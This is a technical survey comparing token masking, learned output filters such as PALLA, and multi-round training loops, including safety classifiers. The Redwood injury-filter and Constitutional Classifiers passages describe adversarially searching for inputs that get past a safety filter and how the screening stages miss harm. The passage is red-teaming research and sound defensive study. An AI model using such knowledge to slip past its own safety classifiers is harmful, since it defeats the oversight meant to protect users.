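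SHIM is less dependable on database queries, where plain masking was still the most accurate method on one of only four tested. SHIM also lacks an exactness theorem like the one for CARS. In a small trial that measured only speed, CARS took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long to return its first valid output, but CARS has learned least at that point. SHIM suits an operator who uses one grammar for many prompts, while CARS suits one who needs many exact samples from a single prompt.

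### Do invalid outputs become wrong ones?

Masking tokens guarantees that a finished output has a valid format, so any remaining errors are in its content. Some of these errors would have occurred without masking, and others replace outputs that would have been invalid. The latter are more dangerous than the invalid outputs they replace, because a program can at least reject an invalid output.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as extracting the details of a receipt. Masking raised the share of outputs that fitted the required schema, a description of the fields and the type of value each must hold, from 79–100%, depending on the model, to 100% for all five. Content also improved. Llama-3.2-1B's average score rose from 0.77 to 0.99 with the better of two masking tools.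 On the receipt task, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini wrote prices as text instead of numbers when unmasked, and masking raised their scores from 0 to 1.

Some content errors persisted. One task called for a web search and an email, and Qwen3-0.6B left out the email with or without a mask because the schema allowed the omission. On the same task, Llama-3.2-1B wrote an email whose body was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The email received full marks because the scoring checked only that it had a body. Chavan wrote the tasks by hand and took one output per task from each model and method, so a single task changes a model's validity rate by seven percentage points. The study is too small to measure how often such failures happen.

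A much larger test found that masking turned most invalid outputs into valid but wrong ones. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave 1,000 short problems to each of three small models. Masking raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of outputs that were both valid and correct fell from 12% to 11%. Valid but wrong outputs rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. One of the models, SmolLM2, did become more accurate with masking.

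In Ray's most striking result, Qwen2.5-1.5B filled in calendar entries for 200 requests, and its accuracy fell from 91.5% to 48% with masking, though every entry was valid with or without it. Wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting, account for almost all of the drop. Masking alone probably doesn't explain this, because if the model almost never writes an invalid entry, α is close to 1 and masking can't change the error rate by more than a few points. The software may have enforced a narrower layout than the validity check required. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports results that fit the limit on masking's effect. For two models whose tool calls were already valid, a schema changed accuracy by 0.0 points. For Qwen3-8B, it raised validity by 15.5 points and accuracy by 5.5, so about a third of the repaired calls were right.

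Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) conclude in *The Format Tax* that most of the accuracy loss happens before masking begins. They gave six open models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and compared free-form answers with answers in four formats. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6 points. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat the answer recovered most of the loss. This is stronger evidence than Chavan's 14 tasks, but the two don't conflict. Chavan compared masked and unmasked answers to prompts that already asked for a format, so the comparison could not show how much asking lowers accuracy.

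Reddy and colleagues found the opposite on one of the same sets of mathematics problems. Asking for a format lowered their six models' scores by at most 5.2 points, while masking lowered them by a further 9 to 28. The schemas may explain the difference. Those in *The Format Tax* have a field for reasoning before the answer, while the example that Reddy and colleagues give has only an answer field, so a masked model has to answer without working through the problem first. Masking can also cause large losses when the schema includes a reasoning field. In *The Format Tax*, GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points on mathematics when a mask enforced XML, a markup format, because it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

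Lee and colleagues exclude tool calls from their conclusion because a mask on tool calls can determine which answers are possible, as well as how the model writes them. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026), by a different Lee, tests this case with three small Qwen3 models in English and Korean. Each model had to name the right tool for a request, or answer "None" if no tool was suitable. The mask allowed only ten tool names and "None". Compared with free writing, masking made the models better at choosing a tool in all six combinations of model and language. But it made them worse at declining in four of the six, by up to 29.5 points, and clearly better in none. An operator who adds a mask to prevent malformed tool calls may therefore get more calls that the model should not have made.

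## What happened when filters were learned from a model's errors in three rounds?

Masking depends on rules written in advance, which may not cover the mistakes a model makes. When Kim and colleagues used a grammar to mask MLIR programs, the models still used operators that do not exist, because the grammar did not rule them out. Their own method, PALLA, instead collects a model's bad outputs on one kind of task and has a larger model write small filters that recognise them. It repeats this twice with the earlier filters running, so each later round shows how the error pattern has changed.

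### How PALLA learns a filter

Each round begins with an oracle marking a batch of outputs as good or bad. PALLA then groups the bad ones by cause. For TypeScript, it uses the first error code that the compiler reports. For MLIR, it uses the compiler's first error message to put each failure into one of eight classes, such as an unknown operator or the wrong number of inputs. If an oracle's results don't include reasons, PALLA can put every failure in a single group, but narrower groups make it easier to write simple filters.

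PALLA then shows each group, along with good outputs for comparison, to GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model that proposes filters as short Python functions. PALLA tests each function on labelled outputs. A function passes if it catches bad outputs from its group and keeps its false triggers within the 1% limit. If a function fails, PALLA sends it back to GPT-5.4-mini with the reason, and discards it after a fixed number of failed revisions.

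The test uses valid outputs from the model and from an outside collection, such as solutions to 390 TypeScript problems. Kim and colleagues added the outside collection because a filter that is harmless on the model's original outputs can still reject valid ones that become common only after filtering.

Many of the functions that pass are very simple. The core of one MLIR filter for Qwen-7B is a search for this pattern:

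`torch\.aten\.(?:softmax|log_softmax|logsumexp)\s`

A filter for MLIR code matches three operator names that MLIR does not have, each followed by a space. Because of the space, the filter triggers only when the name is complete, so it does not reject a longer name that begins the same way. A filter for molecules triggers on the third carbonyl group (a carbon atom double-bonded to an oxygen atom). A filter for summaries triggers when "named", "called", "identified as" or "referred to as" comes before a capitalised word.

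When any filter triggers, the system abandons the draft and samples a new one using the CARS method of Parys and colleagues. The published algorithm does not limit the number of drafts.

In the first round, Kim and colleagues sampled the unfiltered model. In the second, they turned on the filters they had just learned and drew a new batch of the same size, so its failures were ones those filters had missed. The third round did the same with both sets of filters running. Sampling the filtered system focuses the labeling on the errors that are left, in the proportions that a user would encounter. If they had written every filter from one larger batch of unfiltered outputs, most of the failures in it would have been errors that the first few filters already caught.

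### The models and tasks

Kim and colleagues tested five small open models: Qwen2.5 at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma3-12B. They tested each on four main tasks and put a fifth, SQL, in the appendix because it overlapped with the others.

| Task | Oracle | Learning samples per round | Test samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLIR functions | MLIR compiler | 50 | 200 |
| Molecules | Chemistry software | 100 | 200 |
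| Summaries of HR conversations | Leak detector | 500, from 100 conversations | 500, from 50 others |
| TypeScript functions | TypeScript compiler | 500, from 100 problems | 500, from 50 others |
| SQL queries | PostgreSQL database | 130, from 26 questions | 400, from 40 others |

For MLIR and molecules, the model receives the same open-ended request every time. The other three tasks use many different prompts, and the test prompts differ from those used for learning.

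In the molecule task, RDKit, a chemistry program, checks whether a molecule is chemically possible, and a score called QED rates from 0 to 1 how much it resembles a drug. PALLA treats the lowest-scoring molecules in a model's own output as bad. Kim and colleagues say they know little about molecular chemistry and included the task partly to show that the method works without such knowledge.

### What the filters caught

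The table shows the share of each unfiltered model's bad outputs that its own filters recognise after three rounds.

| Task | Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | Llama-8B | Gemma-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLIR | 74.7% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 49.2% | 64.2% |
| Molecules | 44.9% | 58.1% | 46.5% | 59.6% | 74.3% |
| Summaries | 95.3% | 92.7% | 82.7% | 90.8% | 55.6% |
| TypeScript | 99.3% | 71.3% | 74.4% | 94.1% | 4.0% |
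| SQL | 75.3% | 27.0% | 46.2% | 8.7% | 24.1% |

Some of these figures are uncertain. Gemma leaked private data in only nine of its 500 summaries, so the 95% confidence interval for its 55.6% figure runs from 22% to 89%. For Qwen-14B on TypeScript, the appendix gives a conflicting 43.6%.

A few filters catch many of the bad programs because each model repeats the same mistakes. Qwen-7B has 20 filters for MLIR. The three most active recognise 51.7% of its bad programs, and all 20 together recognise 74.2%. The filter for softmax operators stopped 130 drafts while the system produced 200 programs.

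Filters learned for one model often work badly on another. On average, a model's MLIR filters caught 69.4% of its own errors and 24.4% of other models'. For molecules, the averages were 56.7% and 13.9%. Even within the same family, Qwen-14B's MLIR filters caught 84.8% of its own errors but 11.8% of Qwen-7B's. Summary filters transferred much better, at 83.4% and 68.1%, because leaking a name was the most common error for every model. The gap was smallest for TypeScript, at 68.6% and 65.3%, partly because some filters reject too much, such as the one against blank space at the start of an output.

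The share of Qwen-14B's MLIR programs that compiled rose from 27.5% to 71.0%, the largest gain of the five models. Across the five models, the system used an average of 60.5% more tokens per released program, counting abandoned drafts.

The filters clearly raised the share of valid molecules for Llama-8B. The gain for Qwen-1.5B was significant only at the looser 90% level, and the other three models already produced valid molecules at least 83.5% of the time. QED scores rose for three models, but not significantly for Qwen-1.5B or Qwen-14B. The filters increased token use by an average of 31.3%, or about nine tokens per molecule.

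Every model except Gemma produced significantly more summaries without leaks. The number of permitted details in each summary stayed about the same, so the filters do not seem to have reduced leaks by favouring summaries with little content. The extra cost averaged 26.5%.

On TypeScript, Qwen-1.5B improved most. With 132 filters, the share of its programs that compiled rose from 16% to 70%, similar to unfiltered Llama-8B. The filters also raised the number of tokens needed per released program from 46 to 467. That is nearly three times as many as unfiltered Llama-8B uses, but each Qwen-1.5B token takes roughly a fifth as much computation, so the filtered model may still need less computation overall.

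Qwen-1.5B also solved more of the 50 test problems at least once in ten tries. The main text gives the change as 16 to 29, but the appendix gives it as 13 to 29 and describes it as an increase of 16. The 16 in the main text is probably the size of the increase, reported as the starting value by mistake. No other model solved more than two extra problems, which is unsurprising because PALLA learns only from compiler errors.

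Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, found a similar gap with a mask that enforces TypeScript's type rules. In one comparison using Gemma-2-2B, the mask raised the share of programs that compiled from 91.1% to 93.2%, but the share that passed their tests fell from 33.6% to 31.8%.

**SQL.** Only Qwen-1.5B improved significantly, from 25.2% valid queries to 37.8%.

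### How the errors changed after the first round

Qwen-1.5B's TypeScript errors show the shift most clearly. Before filtering, 260 of 500 programs failed with error code TS1005, which the compiler gives when punctuation such as a semicolon is missing. Another 23 failed with TS2304, which means "Cannot find name", according to a copy of the compiler's message list hosted by Apache. With the first round of filters running, TS1005 errors fell to 7 in 500 and TS2304 errors rose to 51. GPT-5.4-mini then had enough examples to write an effective filter for TS2304.

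Kim and colleagues do not give an acceptance rate, but their counts allow a rough estimate of how much TS2304 errors should have increased. Suppose the first round removed only TS1005 errors. The other outputs would then grow from 240 to 493 in 500, a factor of 2.05, and the 23 TS2304 errors would grow to about 47. The difference between that and the observed count of 51 could easily be due to chance, so resampling could have more than doubled the number of TS2304 errors without any change in the model.

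The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first round also produced filters for other errors. The more of those errors the filters removed, the more common TS2304 should have become. If 16% of the batch was valid, as in the test, and the filters removed every error except TS2304 and the last few TS1005s, the predicted TS2304 count would be about 110. The filters may also have removed some TS2304 errors, and acceptance rates probably varied across the 100 problems. The observed count is consistent with the first-round filters removing little besides TS1005, but other combinations of these factors could produce the same count.

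The paper is also inconsistent about which filter the second round produced. The main text describes Qwen-1.5B's most active TypeScript filter as a second-round filter against TS2304. The table lists it as an r1 filter against TS1003 ("Identifier expected") that stops programs that put import statements inside the solution. The appendix numbers the rounds from 0 while the main table mostly numbers them from 1, so "r1" may be a leftover label for the second round, but that would not explain the different error codes.

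Filters learned in later rounds also caught common errors in other tasks. The appendix lists the two most active filters for each model, ten per task. For MLIR, eight come from the first round and two from the second. For molecules, five come from the first round, one from the second and four from the third. Molecules may be a special case, since PALLA defines a bad QED score relative to the model's other scores. If it resets the threshold each round, there will always be a lowest-scoring group to learn from.

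The TypeScript shift was large because one error made up more than half of the outputs, which seems unusual. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), syntax errors such as a missing semicolon caused on average only 9.0% of the compilation failures on one set of problems and 4.9% on another. Qwen-1.5B's failure rate is also surprisingly high. Biagiola and colleagues found that 79% to 87% of the programs written by Gemma-2-2B, a model of similar size, compiled on 390 TypeScript problems from the same benchmark. The models differ, but the prompts in Kim and colleagues' study may have caused some of Qwen-1.5B's failures. If 79% of outputs had been valid for every problem, no filter without false triggers could have made another error more than about 1.27 times as common.

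### Does rescaling predict the final results?

The same reasoning gives a prediction for the share of valid outputs after all three rounds. Let v be the share of the unfiltered model's outputs that are valid and c the share of bad outputs that the filters catch. If there are no false triggers and every prompt behaves alike, the share of valid outputs after filtering should be

v/(v + (1 − v)(1 − c)).

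Kim and colleagues report v and c for several cases but do not make this comparison. The predictions in the table are calculated from their figures.

| Model and task | Test prompts | Valid before | Errors caught | Predicted validity | Observed validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B, MLIR | 1 | 27.5% | 84.8% | 71% | 71.0% |
| Qwen-1.5B, TypeScript | 50 | 16.0% | 99.3% | 96% | 70.0% |
| Qwen-1.5B, SQL | 40 | 25.2% | 75.3% | 58% | 37.8% |
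| Qwen-7B, SQL | 40 | 63.0% | 27.0% | 70% | 67.5% |

The prediction matches the observed figure very closely for MLIR, where the prompt never changes. Of 200 unfiltered programs, 55 are valid and 145 are invalid. The filters catch 123 of the invalid programs, which leaves 55 valid and 22 invalid, so 71% should be valid. The match is this close partly by luck, because the confidence interval for the share of errors caught gives predictions from 64% to 80%, and the observed figure comes from only 200 programs.

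For TypeScript, the pooled calculation overestimates the share of valid programs by 26 points. Of 500 unfiltered programs, 80 are valid and 420 are not, and the filters miss only three of the 420. The calculation therefore predicts 80 valid programs for every three invalid ones, or about 96% valid. But 150 of the 500 programs that the filtered system released did not compile, so only 70% were valid. The share of existing errors that the filters caught was a poor guide to how many errors the filtered system would release.

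Differences between prompts are a likely cause, since they can make pooled calculations badly wrong. An invented example shows they could account for the whole gap. Suppose that on 30 of the 50 problems, 26.3% of drafts are valid and the filters catch every error. On the other 20, only 0.5% of drafts are valid, and 1.5% contain an error that the filters miss.

Over all 50 problems, 16% of drafts are then valid and the filters catch 99.3% of the errors, as in the study. With the filters running, the 30 easier problems always get a valid program. On the 20 harder ones, the filters accept only 2% of drafts, and three-quarters of those are invalid. Overall, 70% of the final programs are valid, the same share that Kim and colleagues observed.

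Many other splits would fit equally well, so the match does not prove that this split occurred. But on the summary task, some prompts did trigger the filters far more than others. Qwen-7B kept producing people's names when summarizing a few conversations, and for the worst of these the system used 2,139 tokens per summary, compared with an unfiltered average of 143. That one conversation, out of 50, accounts for more than a third of the model's extra token use. For Qwen-1.5B on TypeScript, the tenfold increase in tokens also suggests that some problems took many drafts, although the released programs may have been longer than the unfiltered ones.

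Other explanations seem weaker. False triggers would have had to remove about 91% of the valid programs to lower the pooled prediction to 70%, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in solved problems. An overestimate of the share of errors the filters caught is also unlikely to explain the gap, because even the lower end of the confidence interval, 98.3%, would predict 92% valid programs. Acceptance rates for each problem would settle the question, but the study does not report them.

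The SQL results also fall below the predictions, by 20 points for Qwen-1.5B but by less than three for Qwen-7B. Qwen-7B produced valid SQL more often to begin with, and its filters caught far fewer errors. Uneven acceptance should matter less for Qwen-7B because its filters reject fewer drafts.

### Where the method failed

PALLA needs examples of bad outputs to learn filters. Gemma's TypeScript programs compiled 95% of the time, so a batch of 500 contained only 25 failures. The filters learned from these failures caught 4% of Gemma's errors and did not significantly improve its compile rate. Qwen-7B had a similar problem with SQL, where its 48 bad queries fell into seven groups, with an average of about seven queries per group.

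A larger batch would help, as Kim and colleagues point out, but it has to grow quickly as models improve. Gemma would need about 8,400 tries to produce as many bad programs as Qwen-1.5B produces in 500. Biagiola and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B's TypeScript compiled 95% to 98% of the time without any filter, so a shortage of bad programs like Gemma's may be normal for stronger models.

Llama-8B often wrote SQL queries that used a column called `results.status`, which does not exist. GPT-5.4-mini proposed a filter for this mistake, but the filter also triggered on the beginning of `results.statusId`, a valid column, so PALLA's validation test correctly rejected it. The remaining filters for Llama-8B caught fewer than 9% of its bad queries.

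It seems that a prefix filter could soundly catch this error, although Kim and colleagues give it as an example of one that a prefix filter cannot. The filter could wait for the next character, as the softmax filter does, and trigger only if the column name ends after `status`. It would act slightly later but would not trigger on `results.statusId`. The failure may therefore come from the filters that GPT-5.4-mini proposed rather than from prefix filters in general.

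Llama-8B's TypeScript errors are harder to explain. The filters significantly raised its compile rate compared with the unfiltered model, but between some rounds the rate did not rise and the errors only changed from one kind to another. Filtering also raised the number of tokens per released program from 168 to 839. Llama-8B often finished a program and then added an explanation in ordinary English, which made the output invalid. A filter could catch this only after the model had written nearly the whole draft, which was then discarded.

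When rescaling alone replaces one error with another, it should normally raise the compile rate too, because it also makes good outputs more common. But if the model almost never writes a valid program for a problem, a new draft will almost always contain a different error. If most of the remaining errors came from such problems, another round could change the errors while hardly affecting the compile rate. False triggers could also have cancelled out a gain, or the gain could have been too small to detect in 500 samples. Kim and colleagues do not publish Llama-8B's error counts for each round, which would help distinguish these explanations, and they leave open whether more rounds would have raised its compile rate.

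## How do other multi-round procedures deal with the shift?

PALLA repeatedly samples the current system, labels the samples and updates the system, a loop common in machine learning. Researchers have used it for game-playing programs, face detectors and text filters, and in each case an update changes what the system produces or encounters next. The procedures differ mainly in what they carry over between rounds and in what researchers can prove about the result.

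| Procedure | Labelled in each round | Kept for later rounds | Proven result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, for copying an expert | Situations that the learner's own actions led to | All labelled data | Mistakes grow in proportion to the length of the task, under some conditions |
| Detector cascade | Non-faces that every earlier stage accepted | Every earlier stage | None about the next stage |
| Learning with an invalidity oracle | Outputs of the current model | Invalid outputs and all earlier models | Almost no invalid output, and close to the best coverage of real data |
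| Injury filter | Texts meant to get past the current filter | All labelled data | None |
| PALLA | Outputs of the system with its current filters | All earlier filters | None about the error rate |

### Learning from an expert

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert, such as a person steering a kart in a video game. The obvious method is to record the expert and train the program to choose the same action in each recorded situation. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why this often fails. A small steering error takes the kart somewhere the expert never went. The program has no example to follow there, so it makes more errors.

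If the program errs with probability ε in the expert's situations, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, instead of Tε. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. Suppose it is wrong 0.1% of the time when it sees the correct previous item. When it has to rely on its own previous answer, their formula gives an average of 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps instead of 0.1. Over 200 steps, the average nearly quadruples to 17.7, compared with 0.2 when the program sees the correct previous items.

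DAgger also starts with a recording of the expert. In every later round, the program plays, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. A new program then trains on these labels and all the earlier ones. After the last round, the operator keeps the program that performs best in a validation test.

The proof that this works is short. Call a rule for choosing actions a *policy*. A learning method has *no regret* if its average loss over all the rounds approaches that of the best single policy for those same rounds. Retraining on the whole pool has this property when the loss function is strongly convex, which means roughly that it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. Each round scores a policy on the situations that the policy itself led to, and the best policy can't be worse than the average. So at least one policy has a loss, in the situations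 it creates, of no more than

ε_N + γ_N,

where ε_N is the loss of the best single policy over all N rounds, and γ_N is the average regret, which shrinks towards zero as N grows.

To turn this into a limit on cost, let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the later cost if the expert takes over immediately. The learner's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most uTε_N plus a constant. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u stays small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow quadratically.

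The guarantee is also useful only if some policy fits the pooled data well, because otherwise ε_N is large. It applies to the best policy in the series, which may not be the last. The number of rounds it requires grows at least in proportion to T, or with T² if each round contains only a few runs.

The procedure worked better in practice than the theorem guaranteed. In a kart-racing game, with one lap of about 1,000 labelled situations per round, the program almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after 15. Extra laps by the expert didn't help a program trained only on recordings, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a program trained on recordings kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from further back, so the recordings never showed how to get free.

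One drawback of pooling is that early failures stay in the pool. DAgger's Mario travelled an average distance of 2,980 per stage, out of a possible 4,300 or about that, and 3,030 when the expert had taken over some steps in early rounds. Ross and colleagues suggest that without this help, the early rounds filled the pool with examples of Mario stuck in one place.

A procedure needs to keep more from earlier rounds when each update changes the system's inputs more. SEARN, an older method, can replace its policy completely in every round. This made it unstable in the Mario game, but on a handwriting task it did about as well as DAgger, because the policy affected only a small part of each input, its guess at the previous letter.

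The shift is easier to handle for safety filters on single outputs than for the kart. For a fixed prompt, a new filter changes only how often each output appears, so the oracle's old labels stay correct. For example, a program that fails to compile in the first round would still fail in the third. The quadratic growth matters for agents because their accepted outputs become part of their later input.

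### Detector cascades

A cascade keeps its earlier stages running and collects fresh data for each new one. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a cascade that finds faces by scanning small windows of an image, nearly all of which contain no face. The first stage is a very simple test that discards many windows. Each later stage receives only the windows that every earlier stage has accepted. To train each later stage, Viola and Jones ran the unfinished cascade over 9,544 images without faces and collected up to 10,000 windows that it had wrongly accepted. The finished cascade had 38 stages. The examples get harder as the cascade grows, so a later stage that keeps the same share of faces must accept a larger share of the non-faces it receives.

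In a longer version of the paper, Viola and Jones calculate the cascade's overall error rates by multiplying the rates of its stages. If each of ten stages accepts 30% of the non-faces that reach it, the cascade accepts 0.3¹⁰ of all non-faces, or about six in a million. If each stage keeps 99% of the faces that reach it, the cascade keeps 0.99¹⁰ of all faces, or about 90%. The result is exact even when the stages tend to make the same mistakes, because each stage's rate covers only the windows that reach it. Multiplying rates measured on random windows would be correct only if the stages made independent mistakes.

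Viola and Jones also compared a cascade of ten small stages with one large classifier trained on every example the cascade had collected. The two were about equally accurate, but the cascade was nearly ten times as fast. The hard examples seem to have mattered more for accuracy than the separate stages did.

If any stage of a face detector rejects a face, the detector misses it. Likewise, each filter that Kim and colleagues add can reduce misses but also add false triggers.

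An operator can also arrange the stages to have the opposite effect. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a small classifier screens every exchange between a user and the model. It sends suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic in one version, to a larger classifier that makes the decision. The larger classifier removes false alarms but can't catch harmful exchanges that the small one missed. A later version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers.

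### Learning with an invalidity oracle

A cascade's designers learn its error rates only by measuring them. In *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018) instead prove in advance that a multi-round procedure will produce a generative model with almost no invalid output.

The learner has examples of real data, but these are all valid and don't show it what to avoid. It therefore also needs an *invalidity oracle*, which it can query to check whether any given output is invalid. Suppose the valid points form an L shape, and the available models can only generate points evenly within a rectangle. The smallest rectangle that contains all the data also contains a large invalid corner. A rectangle inside one arm of the L generates only valid points but leaves out some of the real data.

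The learner therefore has two aims. *Coverage* means giving real examples a reasonable probability. Each real example that a model would rarely or never produce adds to the model's loss, up to a maximum of M. *Validity* means almost never producing anything the oracle calls invalid. For chosen tolerances ε₁ and ε₂, the learned distribution q̂ must satisfy

Loss(q̂) ≤ Loss(q\*) + ε₁ and Inv(q̂) ≤ ε₂,

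where Inv is the probability of an invalid output and q\* is the best model in the class that never produces one.

Finding such a model within the original class can be infeasible. Hanneke and colleagues give an example with one model for each positive whole number i up to some huge limit. Model i outputs 0 half the time and i the other half. The real data is always 0, and the only valid outputs are 0 and one secret number. A learner that must choose a model from the class has to find the secret number, and each wrong guess rules out only one candidate. If the numbers are 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ candidates.

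The theorem proves the same result for a more natural class of models, each of which has d features and randomly switches each feature in a chosen set on or off. The real data spreads over all d features. Small combinations of features are always valid, but larger ones are valid only if they lie within a secret set of d/3 features. Asking about a small combination, or one with more than d/3 features, therefore reveals nothing about the secret set. Asking about a medium-sized combination can eliminate at most one candidate set from a very long list, so the number of questions needed grows exponentially with d. The constants in the proof are loose, and the list has only about 22,000 candidates at 2,160 features, but it has about 10²⁰ at 10,000 features.

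The solution is to use a system outside the model class. In the secret-number example, a system that always outputs 0 is valid and matches the real data perfectly, but no model in the class always outputs 0. Resampling any of the models with a filter that rejects everything except 0 would produce such a system.

### The algorithm round by round

Hanneke and colleagues' algorithm finds a filter of this kind without knowing the valid outputs in advance:

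1. Collect a set of real examples and start an empty list of invalid outputs.
2. Choose the model in the class that best fits the real examples while giving zero probability to everything on the list.
3. Draw T outputs from that model and ask the oracle about each. If all are valid, stop and use the model as it is.
4. Otherwise, add the invalid outputs to the list and return to step 2, for up to R rounds.
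5. If no model has passed after R rounds, pick one of the R models at random and filter it. Release an output only if at least one model from a later round could also have produced it. Replace any other output with a fixed valid one.

In the secret-number example, the first round might choose model 7. About half of its outputs are 7s, the oracle labels them invalid, and the algorithm adds 7 to the list. The next round chooses another model, which almost certainly fails in the same way. After R rounds, the algorithm picks one of the failed models, perhaps model 7 again. No later model can produce a 7, so the filter replaces every 7 with a valid output, such as 0. Every later model can produce 0, so the zeros pass. The system outputs only zeros, and the algorithm still hasn't found the secret number.

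The general proof of validity uses the same idea. T is large enough that if a round's model often produces invalid outputs that some other model could also produce, the sample will almost certainly include one. That output goes on the list and excludes the other model from later rounds. So for any model that does appear later, the probability that the earlier model produces an invalid output they share is below ε₂/R. There are fewer than R later models, so these probabilities add up to less than ε₂.

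The filter could also reject real data, but only when the chosen model is the last one able to produce that example. This can happen in at most one round per example, so picking the round at random loses at most 1/R of the real data on average. Setting R to 32M/ε₁ keeps the added loss within the tolerance with high probability.

The number of questions to the oracle grows with

M² log|Q| / (ε₁²ε₂),

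where |Q| is the number of models in the class. Because of the logarithm, doubling the number of models adds a fixed amount of work instead of doubling it. The totals can still be large. For a million models, with M = 1, ε₁ = 10% and ε₂ = 1%, the constants in the proof give 320 rounds and about 220 million questions. A compiler could answer that many, but people could not.

Step 5 replaces rejected outputs without redrawing them, so invalid outputs that it fails to reject keep their original probability, and the limit of ε₂ holds as stated. With resampling, the limit would rise to ε₂/α, where α is the chosen model's acceptance rate.

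The theorem doesn't apply directly to ordinary language models, which give every possible text at least a tiny probability. No such model can avoid everything on the list, and the filter in step 5 would accept any output. The algorithm also requires finding the best-fitting model in step 2, which may be very hard.

Hanneke and colleagues also consider a looser goal, in which the learner competes with models that produce some agreed share of invalid output. They give a different algorithm that achieves this with a polynomial number of questions, but leave open whether any algorithm can do it with a practical amount of computation.

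These results describe the worst case. *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) shows that validity can be much easier to guarantee in other cases. If the class contains the true distribution and the learner minimises the usual log-loss, a stricter validity requirement adds little to the number of samples needed. When the boundary between valid and invalid outputs has a simple form, a limited number of questions about validity is often enough.

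### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran its rounds with human labellers. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter for a model that continued fan fiction. The model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and the filter had to reject any continuation that introduced an injury. The filter was a small language model, initially trained on 166,210 labelled examples.

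In each of three rounds, the team gathered examples meant to get past the current filter and trained a new one on the data from every round so far. The rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 examples, and the team removed an equal number of ordinary examples each time to keep the comparison fair. They set the filter to reject any continuation it scored as more than about 0.2% likely to contain an injury. Readers liked the filtered continuations about as much as unfiltered ones.

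| Filter | Misses among 2,447 injuries | Harmless continuations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rounds | 2 | 25.5% |
| After round 1 | 3 | 27.0% |
| After round 2 | 2 | 27.8% |
| After round 3 | 2 | 24.5% |

After the three rounds, people trying to find a failure took about twice as long. The average time rose from 13 to 26 minutes with an editing tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without one. The rounds made no visible difference on ordinary stories, but the test could not have detected even a halving of the miss rate, because two misses in 2,447 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%.

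Redwood's rounds may also have had little effect on ordinary misses because they labelled examples people found by searching for failures, which need not resemble the errors that turn up by chance. DAgger and PALLA label what the system produces or encounters in use, so common errors dominate each batch.

The filter rejected about 25% of random continuations but 50% to 60% of those generated during resampling. Ziegler and colleagues don't explain the difference, but acceptance rates that vary between prompts would produce it. A random test draws one continuation per prompt, while resampling draws more for prompts where few pass.

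Suppose a filter accepts 82% of continuations for 900 of 1,000 prompts and 10% for the other 100. One draw from each prompt gives 252 rejections, or about 25%. If the system retries until every prompt has an accepted continuation, the 900 easy prompts take about 1,098 draws and the 100 hard ones take 1,000. The filter accepts 1,000 of those 2,098 draws and rejects the other 52%.

In general, the share rejected in a random test is 1 minus the average of the prompts' acceptance rates α(x). With no limit on draws, the share rejected during resampling is

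1 − 1/(average of 1/α(x)).

The second figure is always at least as large as the first, and they are equal only if every prompt has the same acceptance rate. The rates varied widely in Ziegler and colleagues' data. Their estimates of how many draws each test prompt would need ranged from 1 to 100, the most their system allowed. For some prompts, including scenes that already described blood or a death, none of the 100 draws passed. This makes it more plausible that uneven acceptance rates also explain why PALLA's TypeScript filters let through more errors than the pooled calculation predicted.

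The Redwood team later judged the project more harshly. They said they had fallen well short of their goal of a filter that never let an injury through, and they regretted the positive tone of their first announcement. A follow-up check showed that the final filter had barely learned the hard examples. With a cutoff of 50% instead of the strict threshold, it classified more than 99% of a held-back set from the third round as harmless, although people had labelled about two-thirds of it as injurious.

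The team thought the filter model was too small to learn from these examples. Pooling can't help much in that case. DAgger's guarantee, for instance, limits errors only relative to the best policy for the pooled data, and the filter seems to have fitted that data badly.

They also suspected that the filter had learned to recognise the style of the hard examples instead of the injuries in them. They had updated the filter only once during the third round, and speculated that retraining it after each of many small batches would have worked better. They did not conclude that the method fails, since their own choices could explain the weak result.

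### Retraining a deployed classifier

A company can run the same loop on a filter that is already in use. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update to the classifier that screens biology requests to Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models. When the classifier triggers, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead. Anthropic judged that a miss could be catastrophic, so it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, knowing that this would cause many false triggers.

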